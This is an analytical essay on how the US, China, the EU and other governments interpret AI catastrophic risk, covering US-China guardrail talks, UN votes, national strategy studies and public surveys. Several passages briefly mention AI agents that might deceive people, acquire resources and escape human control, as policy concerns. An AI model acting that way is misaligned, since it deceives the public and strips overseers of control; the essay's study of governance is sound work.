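Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the UN consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

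This could mean that governments see less danger than companies, academics and campaigners do. I doubt the ranking can support that.

A ranking shows what governments want done first, and a country with no frontier developer may reasonably think it can do more good by training its own experts than by trying to restrain companies in California. Most UN members are in that position, and they would dominate the result if each submission counted equally. The ranking also compares governments as a group with everyone else, so it doesn't show how much the United States and China differ.

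The governments' speeches show three different priorities, but the speakers could hold these even if they agreed on how large the risk is. At the UN, China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the scientific panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. At the July dialogue, Tanner and colleagues report, the American speaker emphasised adoption and growth, while the EU speaker asked for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

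### What Americans and Chinese mean by AI safety

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts provide better evidence of a disagreement about the danger. According to a participant's account in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from May, the Chinese side mostly wanted to discuss existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, content rules and copyright in training data. The Americans wanted to discuss whether future AI agents might deceive people, acquire resources by themselves and escape control.

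The two sides did differ in what they considered urgent. But the Americans in these talks were experts who sound much more like Amodei than like Trump. The Chinese position may also have changed since May, because the intrusion into Hugging Face and the *Qiushi* essay's warning about human survival both came later.

Many of the Chinese objections were about fairness and trust. Some participants argued that if Americans were really worried, they should regulate their own companies first. Others suspected that the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when it is large. They feared that joint safety tests would let American spies examine Chinese models, and that Congress or the next president might abandon any deal. A Chinese official could hold all of these views and still think that loss of control was quite likely.

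The United States has a similar reason to want a deal. Geopolitechs points out that reviewing American models before release would delay them and help Chinese models catch up, unless China reviewed its models too. And if Washington restricted access to a model that was very good at hacking, criminals could wait for a Chinese equivalent.

### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

Officials speak in public to get something, and describing their fears accurately may not help them get it. A negotiator who admits to being terrified of an AI disaster gives the other side a reason to leave them to pay for preventing it. A finance minister may play down a threat to stop people from withdrawing their savings. Exaggerating a danger can also be useful, especially to a government whose foreign competitors would bear the cost of new rules.

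Suppose officials who privately consider the danger small would publicly deny it 80% of the time, and those who consider it large would deny it 60% of the time to calm voters and markets. If an observer starts at even odds, a denial should only slightly raise their estimate of the chance that the official considers the danger small, from 50% to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)).

Expensive actions are more informative. If worried officials would accept a costly safeguard half of the time and unworried ones only a tenth of the time, then an official who accepts it is probably worried, with a chance of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Cheap measures work the other way round. Almost everyone accepts them, so an observer learns much only from a refusal. (All these percentages are invented.)

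None of the leaders and ministers quoted so far gave a probability, which would be easier to compare than a speech. Zhong Yan, the commentator on *Qiushi*'s website, came closest by citing Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%, but did not adopt it as an official figure. Individual researchers have been more willing to give figures. Smith quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

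### From Geneva to "joint guardrails"

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs reports that the Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Official talks then largely stalled. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. The timing suggests that Mythos helped put it there, and the shrinking American lead in AI may have helped too.

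The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May to set up shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models away from terrorists. The Next Web considered Trump's account of the summit more a procedural signal than a substantive announcement.

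Events in September illustrate the gap between what US and Chinese officials say and do about AI. Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On 24 September, Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out this contradiction the same day.

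The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump's own remarks that week had given no reason to expect any of these agreements.

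In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that both countries had "the capability and the responsibility" to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

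When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they again took contrasting approaches: Trump warned about regulation, and Xi asked for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Yet the next day Trump said they "agree that we’re going to do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found little of substance in Trump's account of the trip.

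According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently thinks some AI is dangerous and concludes that his own country should stay ahead.

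So far neither government has had to give up much. Nobody has announced that a company must delay a model or admit foreign inspectors, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agree there that the guardrails will require real sacrifices, the agreement will become much better evidence that both take the danger seriously.

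### What each government has contributed

The least demanding contribution a government could make that year was a vote in the UN General Assembly, which appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations account, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the EU's member states must therefore each have voted in favour or not voted.

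The United States refused to support the panel, even though supporting it would have required almost nothing of it. The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She did not want the UN to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so she was presumably worried about what might follow it. An official with a high risk estimate could share that worry, so the refusal does not necessarily reflect a low one.

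The same month, 85 countries discussed military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed a non-binding declaration that covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, and the United States and China did not, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma".

States can agree completely about a danger and still fail to act. Suppose that a state gives up 3 units of benefit by restraining itself, and that its restraint reduces expected losses by 2 units for itself and 2 for its rival. Whatever its rival does, the state is then 1 unit worse off than if it had not restrained itself. If both restrain themselves, each gives up 3 units but avoids 4 in expected losses, so each is 1 unit better off than if neither had. Neither will go first, though both would prefer joint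 restraint to none.

If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi accepted a narrower version of the same principle nine months after declining to sign the declaration. Each government probably found the principle easier to accept directly from its main rival, since it seems unlikely that both had come to fear autonomous weapons in the meantime. Other explanations are possible, including that they disliked the declaration's other 19 points.

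| Measure | Who took part | Who refused | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The EU welcomed it; China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE did not oppose it | United States | Almost none |
| February declaration on military AI | Germany, France and the Netherlands signed; unclear for India and the Gulf states | United States and China | Little, because it is not binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (29 founding signatories) | China leads it; unclear for the others | Unclear | Probably some money and staff, mainly China's |
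| AI Opportunity statement (35 signatories) | United States leads it; unclear for the others | Unclear | None; it supports growth |
| US-China incident channel | United States and China | Not open to others | Information, if anyone sends an alert |
| Official testing of frontier models | United States and EU, with India gaining access to Mythos in November | – | Staff, computing power and money |
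| Binding safety rules for frontier models | EU | United States | Enforcement staff; developers bear most of the cost |

Two of these measures hardly count as contributions to safety. In the AI Opportunity statement, governments endorsed faster growth. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai, might eventually do useful safety work. But it would also increase Chinese influence, so China has reason to fund it regardless of how dangerous AI is.

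Testing AI models uses scarce experts and can delay a product. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements in May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Comparing the contributions with the statements

If governments contributed in proportion to the fear they express, China and the EU would have contributed the most and the United States and the UAE the least. The EU partly fits this pattern. It has the strictest rules for frontier models, but those rules cost Europeans little, and EU lawmakers postponed more expensive ones in the Digital Omnibus.

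In China and the United States, what officials say about the danger does not closely match what they contribute. Despite China's warnings about loss of control, its officials have not visibly restricted open-weight models, a contribution that would require a major sacrifice. Trump called an AI takeover a hoax while a centre in his Commerce Department was arranging to test models from five leading developers. This testing may be the most valuable contribution in the table, because most frontier developers are American.

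This mismatch supports the view that governments disagree largely over costs and priorities, but it does not prove that they agree about the danger. Trump may sincerely consider an AI takeover absurd and want the tests only because he is worried about hacking.

One way to tell whether a government doubts a danger or is just unwilling to contribute is to look at how it protects itself. A state that secures its own banks keeps most of the benefit, so worried officials have little reason to refuse. There is strong evidence of this kind on hacking, including the American hold on new models in June, India's deadline for critical patches, the EU's tests of Mythos 5 and Chen Yixin's proposal for early warnings, though there is less from the Gulf. Governments therefore seem to agree that AI-assisted hacking is a serious danger, and their disputes are mostly about who gets the best models first.

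Governments do much less to protect themselves against loss of control. Neither the Chinese guidelines on agents nor the American memorandum is a plan for surviving an AI system that nobody can stop. Officials in most capitals may consider this unlikely, or they may think that no country could protect itself alone, in which case the absence of plans does not show how seriously they take the danger. Governments probably disagree about this danger, as do officials within each government, but the public evidence is not enough to tell how much.

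### How to find out what officials believe

A confidential survey could measure how much governments disagree about the danger if officials in every capital answered the same precise question. For example, it could ask how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, an AI system that nobody can shut down for a week will cause more than $10 billion of damage.

The survey should then ask officials which safeguards they would accept if no other country followed, and which they would accept if all the others did the same. Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing both put the chance near 10%, and both would accept a long delay to new models only if it applied to everyone. Their dispute would be about who bears the burden of delay. If one group answered 1% and the other 20%, and they still differed on what they would accept under a joint rule, they would disagree about the danger itself.

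Officials might still lie, especially if they expected a leak. Researchers can partly solve this with randomised response, a method for asking sensitive questions. Each official secretly flips a coin before answering whether they think the chance exceeds 5%. Those who get heads must answer yes, and those who get tails answer truthfully. A leaked "yes" then reveals little about that official's view, but researchers can still estimate the group's opinion. If 65% answer yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 15 from the half who got tails, so roughly 30% of officials really think the chance is above 5%.

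The disadvantage is a loss of precision. With 100 officials in each country, the margin of error on that 30% would be about 19 points, and researchers could be confident that a gap between two countries was real only if it exceeded about 26 points. Few governments have 100 officials who know frontier AI well. Researchers would also have to persuade those governments to take part, and officials who benefit from their rivals' uncertainty might prefer not to.

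## Are these interpretations lasting national traits?

If strategic culture determines how officials interpret AI risk, interpretations should differ between countries with different histories and outlast particular leaders. Researchers who compared official AI documents found fewer national differences than the usual talk of American, Chinese and European models suggests. The US government also reversed its position on frontier AI in under 15 months.

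### Comparing the official documents

*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the differences are deep-rooted. It compares the United States, China and the EU in pairs and traces their policies to national narratives, meaning collective stories about who a people are and what their government should do about technology. According to the paper, these stories shape which benefits and harms officials see in AI, and economic interests are only part of the explanation.

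One difficulty with this approach is that a long history contains many stories. An analyst could trace a hands-off American policy to the lone inventor in a garage, and a strict one to the Food and Drug Administration. Unless the analyst picks the story before looking at the policy, the explanation does not meet Johnston's requirement that it be testable. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) also finds a distinct narrative for each of the three powers, but it suggests that the competition may be driven by a desire for status, which is not unique to any one country.

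*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) found more agreement among 31 documents from 2015 to 2023, 11 of them Chinese, 11 American and nine European. Documents from all three groups describe AI as a tool for solving national problems, treat its risks as manageable and see it as a military asset. The European documents discuss risks most openly and stress human oversight. The Chinese documents concentrate on technical flaws, and the American ones on getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

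These are differences of emphasis within a shared belief that good engineering can keep AI under control. The sample ends before the findings of 2026, which cast doubt on that belief. Many of the Chinese passages that Schmid and colleagues quote also come from a Tsinghua University institute, so they may not represent the Party leadership's views.

Antoine and Chalmers make the widest comparison of themes in *How countries write their AI futures*, first published in LSE Business Review. They scored the latest national strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores are based on meaning rather than keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different words. They then grouped countries with similar scores across all eight themes.

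| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, Canada, South Korea |
| Low-salience (little on any theme) | United Arab Emirates, Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

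These groups would be hard to explain by culture, since Germany is grouped with Saudi Arabia, and the UAE with Finland. However, the groups also depend on the method. In Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, an earlier study of 34 countries, Sweden and the UAE had identical profiles, but here they are in different groups.

The American strategy in this analysis is the Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan. Antoine and Chalmers point out that the legislative recommendations the administration issued in March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on their map. If two documents from the same administration put the country in different positions, its position can't be a fixed national trait.

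Faveri and Bhasin (2026) used a simpler method in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They read 74 English-language strategies and recorded whether each contained a given goal, approach or principle. Ethical use of AI appears in 68 of them, the goal of becoming an AI leader in 59, and human rights as a goal in only 23.

Nearly all of these strategies include ethical use, so two picked at random would match on it about 85% of the time. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing from two governments both endorsing it. The strategies split more evenly on human rights, so comparing them on that goal is more informative. But Faveri and Bhasin found that EU member states mention human rights as a goal more often than the European Commission does, which counts against treating rights as the distinguishing concern of Brussels.

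### What document counts leave out

Antoine and Chalmers scored eight themes, none of which is catastrophic risk. Their scores measure how much a text engages with a theme, and may not capture which side it takes. This could explain why the Trump administration, which left the Paris climate agreement, is in a group labelled for climate. Faveri and Bhasin's yes-or-no coding has a similar limit, since it counts a single sentence on ethics as much as a chapter.

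Governments also borrow from one another. Researchers at George Mason University found that Spanish and Portuguese plans cluster with Latin American ones, and they suspect that states learn from countries that share their language and colonial past. If so, history matters mainly because it affects which countries' plans officials read before writing their own.

These documents are meant to persuade. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies and spent six months observing three committees that were drafting them. They found that the drafters deliberately used emotional language, contrasting fear with hope to create urgency.

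Counting themes can show what officials want readers to notice, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is or what they would conclude if a model broke into a company's network. To learn that, researchers would have to compare what officials in each country said about the same finding, which none of these studies did.

### Disagreement inside each country

For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2026) interviewed 40 experts, 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. They found that government and industry in the United States promoted a race for global dominance, while academics, campaigners and journalists there mostly described AI as a tool for which people are responsible. Many German academics also held this second view, so an American professor might agree more with a German colleague than with an official in Washington. German companies wanted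 looser regulation than German officials and campaigners did.

Interviewees in China hoped AI would help with problems such as inequality and crime, but they criticised their own technology industry as impatient for returns. Some admired the EU's data protection law. Richter and colleagues probably understated the disagreement in China because they could interview only people from Chinese companies and universities. Journalists declined, and few independent groups there work on AI. The clearest similarity between the three countries was a fear of being left behind.

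The sharpest disagreements about risk also cross borders. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the views that AI could wipe out humanity, that it should be developed as fast as possible, and that its real harms are present ones such as surveillance and bias. It represents each view with one manifesto, and all three manifestos come from people or organisations based in the United States. An American president can therefore find a domestic argument for almost any policy on AI.

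### The American reversal of 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results to the government. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data. Developers did not need approval to release a model. Biden also told the standards agency NIST to write testing guidelines.

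The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model named three abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. An American president had thus included loss of control in an official document almost a year before it appeared in China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Two days after signing the order, the United States joined China, the EU, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in accepting, in the Bletchley Declaration, that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

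Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new position at the Paris AI summit on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, and spoke instead about opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and protecting workers as the industry grows. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (The Washington Times, 2025). But he said this did not mean all safety concerns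 "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. But Biden's testing requirements had been in force in the United States a month before the speech, so this framing makes a dispute between two American administrations look like one between the United States and Europe.

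Voters had chosen a different president in those 15 months, but the country's history had not changed and the evidence of dangerous capabilities had not weakened.

Descriptions of national character can go out of date just as quickly. *The quest for national AI success across the globe*, an earlier comparison of strategies, described the United States as leading the West in putting guardrails on AI, while China put very little effort into preventing harm. By September 2026 Chinese regulators were naming loss of control as a core risk and Trump was calling it a hoax. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts a West that treats AI as a risk with a China that treats it as a national mission. Its evidence about the United States is the AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022.

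### The case for an American trait

A defender of cultural explanations could reply that Biden and Trump both wanted American leadership in AI but disagreed about how to achieve it. Biden restricted chip exports to China. Trump signed an order on maintaining American AI leadership in 2019, during his first term. In Paris, Vance called the United States the leader in AI and said that "our administration plans to keep it that way", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. Richter and colleagues connect this ambition to a long-standing American story about "being #1".

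The reply is fairly convincing about the national priority. Although 59 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 strategies also aim at AI leadership, some of those governments seek a more modest kind. Kenya, for example, hopes to become Africa's leading AI hub. Few countries expect to lead the world in AI, but American officials of both parties expect the United States to.

The idea of a race with China is a much weaker explanation of how officials interpret the danger. Biden's officials concluded that a leading country should know what its most powerful models can do, while Trump's concluded that reporting requirements would slow the country down. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) finds that the idea can also support opposing policies within a single administration. It encourages officials to leave American companies alone, but it also ties AI to national security,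 which encourages them to review and license the technology, so the idea alone doesn't predict which policy they will choose.

Interpretations have also changed under the same leaders. Indian ministers went from rejecting a dedicated AI law to preparing one in less than a year, and China's official documents gave loss of control more prominence between 2024 and 2026. Even Trump softened his tone within two months in autumn 2026.

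The EU looks steadier, since its rules for frontier models took effect on schedule. But its laws are also harder to change. Amending one requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, whereas a US president can revoke an executive order in a day. European policy may therefore last longer than American policy even if European officials change their minds just as often.

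### Do citizens share their officials' readings?

If an attitude to AI risk were part of a national culture, ordinary citizens would probably share it with their officials. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and said which was better. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

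Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. Four of the countries are relevant here.

| Country | Safety or innovation first? | National or international rules? | Official position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference | Keep the lead and avoid strict regulation |
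| Germany | Safety, strongly | International | EU rules for frontier models |
| India | Safety, modestly | International | Development first, with an AI law in preparation |
| China | No statistically significant preference | National | Development and security together, with a new international AI organisation |

Germans' views were closest to those of their officials, and Americans' were furthest. Chinese respondents preferred national rules while their government was founding an international body. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so their results provide little evidence about how people regard loss of control.

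Other surveys confirm the mismatch between American public opinion and government policy. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's economy. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The US government became less cautious about AI over the same period.

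In some countries, public attitudes seem to match those of officials. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in China, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Nigeria trust AI more than people in richer economies do, and are more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. But these six countries have little strategic history in common. The business school classes them all as emerging economies, where people report more benefits from AI. Wealth does not fully explain the difference in trust either, because trust is also fairly high in Norway, Singapore and Switzerland.

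Public attitudes can also change quickly, which makes them hard to describe as lasting national traits. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, concern about AI in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country surveyed.

People trust some major powers more than others to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures may partly reflect people's general opinions of the three powers.

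A culturalist could object that strategic culture belongs to officials and experts, as Snyder's original definition implies, so public opinion is irrelevant. Lundgren and Tallberg offer some support for this, finding that respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other respondents. But that result combines all seven countries, so the difference looks more like a trait of elites than of nations.

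### What would count as a lasting trait

The next American president takes office in January 2029. If a Democrat wins and still imposes no testing or reporting duties on frontier developers, Trump's interpretation of the evidence was probably not just his party's. If the duties return, the interpretation belonged to his party rather than the country. A president who restored them and also kept advanced chips from China would fit the narrower claim that only the American wish to lead in AI is lasting.

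China and the Gulf monarchies change leaders much less often, so researchers would have to check whether their interpretations persist after other changes, such as a Chinese model taking the lead or demand for Gulf computing power collapsing.

In a blind test of all six capitals, researchers could collect ten official statements from each about a major finding. They would paraphrase the statements, since a phrase like "coordinate development and security" would identify Beijing as the source. Specialists would then try to match each statement to its capital. They would get about 10 of the 60 right by guessing, and a score of 16 or more would be unlikely to be luck.

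The researchers would repeat the test several years later, after leaders or circumstances had changed, and let the specialists use only the old statements as a guide. If the specialists still did well, the interpretations would be both distinct and lasting. If they had done well the first time but now did no better than chance, the interpretations would have belonged to particular governments rather than to their countries.

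## Culture, interest or access: which explains the differences best?

Several governments changed their views of AI risk after an election or a shift in circumstances, so national tradition cannot fully explain why they differ. The main rival explanations are national interest and access to evidence.

Suppose a new model breaks into a well-defended test network. If culture best explains the differences, officials in two countries will disagree about what the break-in means even if their countries have similar AI industries and have both tested the model. If interest explains them best, officials' views will depend on their country's position in AI. Those in the leading country will want to keep the capability from rivals, while those in a challenger will suspect the leader of exaggerating the danger to hold them back. Officials in a country that buys its AI will worry about being cut off,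 and those in a country that hosts data centres will worry about losing customers. If access explains the differences best, officials who have tested the model will judge it differently from those who have only read about it.

Culture, interest and access are hard to separate because they often occur together. The United States has its own political traditions, leads in AI and gets early access to most frontier models, so someone who studied only the United States could attribute its interpretation of the evidence to any of the three. Comparing governments that share one of these features but not the others helps separate them.

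### Biotechnology: similar science, different rules

The best precedent for the cultural explanation is *Designs on Nature* (2005), in which the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff compares three decades of biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain, Germany and the EU. Officials there had much the same science but adopted different policies. The examples below come from her shorter paper, *In the democracies of DNA* (2005).

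| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control on innovation | The market, with courts settling complaints afterwards | Expert bodies | Detailed laws |
| Fertility treatment | Private clinics decide most questions | A national authority licenses clinics | Surrogacy banned, and no more than three embryos created, all of which doctors must implant |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal money only for cell lines that existed before August 2001 | Research allowed on embryos up to about 14 days old | No creating or destroying embryos for research, but scientists may import older cells |
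| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Almost 75% of the world's GM acreage in 2000 | One crop approved and two refused in 2004 | A 2004 law with a national register and damages for neighbours whose fields are contaminated |

Someone who knew only how these countries regulated fertility treatment could have guessed that Americans would welcome GM crops and Germans would write a strict law. This nearly meets Johnston's standard, which is that the evidence for a belief must come from outside the decision that the belief is used to explain.

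But the same person would not have guessed that Britain would become the most reluctant of the three to grow GM crops. British policy was fairly permissive until 1996, when the public learned that government experts had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to people, and had concealed their doubts. Consumers then turned against GM food as well. The American limits on stem cell research are another exception, which Jasanoff attributes to domestic politics, specifically President George W. Bush's need to keep anti-abortion voters in his coalition. Interest could also explain the American enthusiasm for GM crops, since American companies were among the first to sell them.

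Jasanoff studies political culture, which she defines as the "systematic means by which a political community makes binding collective choices". This includes courts, expert committees and habits of argument, so it is broader than strategic culture. Political culture may be better at explaining how a government makes decisions than how much danger its officials see.

Officials can also agree on a result but disagree about what it implies. In *Regulatory diversity*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Erik Millstone describes how regulators on both sides of the Atlantic used the term "substantial equivalence" for a GM food that closely resembled its ordinary version. American regulators took the term to mean that the food presented no problems, while European regulators came to treat it as only a starting point for assessment.

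An older case resembles the disagreements over AI even more closely. American authorities judged the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin to be carcinogenic and British authorities did not, although both had the same evidence. *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain* (Gillespie, Eva and Ron Johnston, 1979) found no single cause for the difference. The evidence was uncertain, the two countries applied different standards of carcinogenicity and gave the decision to different kinds of agency, and cultural and economic considerations also played a part.

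Different standards could easily produce the same kind of split over AI. One agency might call a model dangerous if it completes a simulated attack even once, and another only if it succeeds against a defended network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview met the first standard, but nobody had shown that it met the second.

### Ozone and acid rain: vulnerability and cost

The best precedent for explaining the differences by interest comes from environmental negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta proposed in 1994 that a state's position depends on how much the pollution damages it (its ecological vulnerability) and what it would pay to cut emissions (its abatement cost). Each factor can be low or high, which gives four categories of state. They restated the theory and reviewed its record in *National Self-interest* (2002).

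| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystanders | Pushers |
| **High abatement cost** | Draggers | Intermediates |

Pushers demand strict rules because they gain a lot from them at little expense, while draggers resist them because they gain little at great expense. Bystanders could afford strict rules but have little reason to want them. Intermediates want protection but would find it expensive.

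The theory largely fitted the negotiations over the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, although West Germany, classed as a dragger, and the United States, classed as an intermediate, both supported large reductions by the end. It fitted less well with a European agreement to cut sulphur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30%. Only the pushers behaved as expected, while most states in the other three categories did little.

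In 1995 Rowlands tested the theory on climate change, and 11 of 24 countries acted as it predicted. He sorted countries into three kinds of response. If these were equally common, random guessing would get about 8 right, and 11 or more about one time in seven, so his result only weakly supports the theory.

The theory resembles the earlier condition for contributing to safety, p × L × r > c, with vulnerability replacing p × L and abatement cost replacing c. It omits r, the share of the risk that a state could remove by itself, because it concerns the rules a state wants everyone to follow. Small island nations can want strict limits on greenhouse gases even though their own cuts would barely slow sea-level rise. Similarly, a government with no frontier developers may call for strict limits on frontier models.

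For AI, the half of the theory about costs correctly predicts that EU officials would be more open to a slowdown than Emirati officials.

Vulnerability is harder to use as an explanation. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that states act on the vulnerability they perceive, and give the example of West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s when Germans learned how badly the rain had damaged their forests. Foresters could count dying trees, but nobody can yet measure a country's exposure to loss of control over AI in a comparable way. An analyst therefore has to ask officials how vulnerable they think their country is, and their answer is already an interpretation of the evidence, which is what the theory should explain.

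*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has the same difficulty. It argues that self-interested states gain more room to cooperate as the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI rises, and it cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as one sign that this is happening. Trump has since revoked the order, which suggests that the perceived cost can also fall, at least in the White House.

### What Chinese readers see

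Access could mean being able to read the evidence or to test the model. Chinese readers can clearly read the evidence. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. All four essays appear to be freely available in China. They include *AI 2027*, a scenario about an American-Chinese race to build superintelligence, and Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Chinese coverage of each of these two probably reached more than a million readers. Of the articles and posts collected, 85% took no position for or against the essays.

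Chinese writers did change some of the content. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% of those about Amodei's essay did. The financial outlet Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without orders from the state.

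This weakens the claim that people in China reach different conclusions because they see different evidence. They can read the arguments about superintelligence and loss of control in detail, but they often don't see the accusation against their own government, which would give them a reason to distrust the author. If the cuts have any effect on readers, they probably make Western warnings seem more sincere. But officials can read the originals and know that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

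Duff's evidence is limited because a neutral summary of an essay does not show that the summary's author agrees with it. State-affiliated organizations also showed little interest. One state outlet, The Paper, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Chinese officials also could not run Mythos, and reading about a model is no substitute for running it.

### Does closer contact change people's minds?

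An access explanation needs evidence that people who know the technology better judge its risks differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to study safety, so the result does not show that familiarity causes concern.

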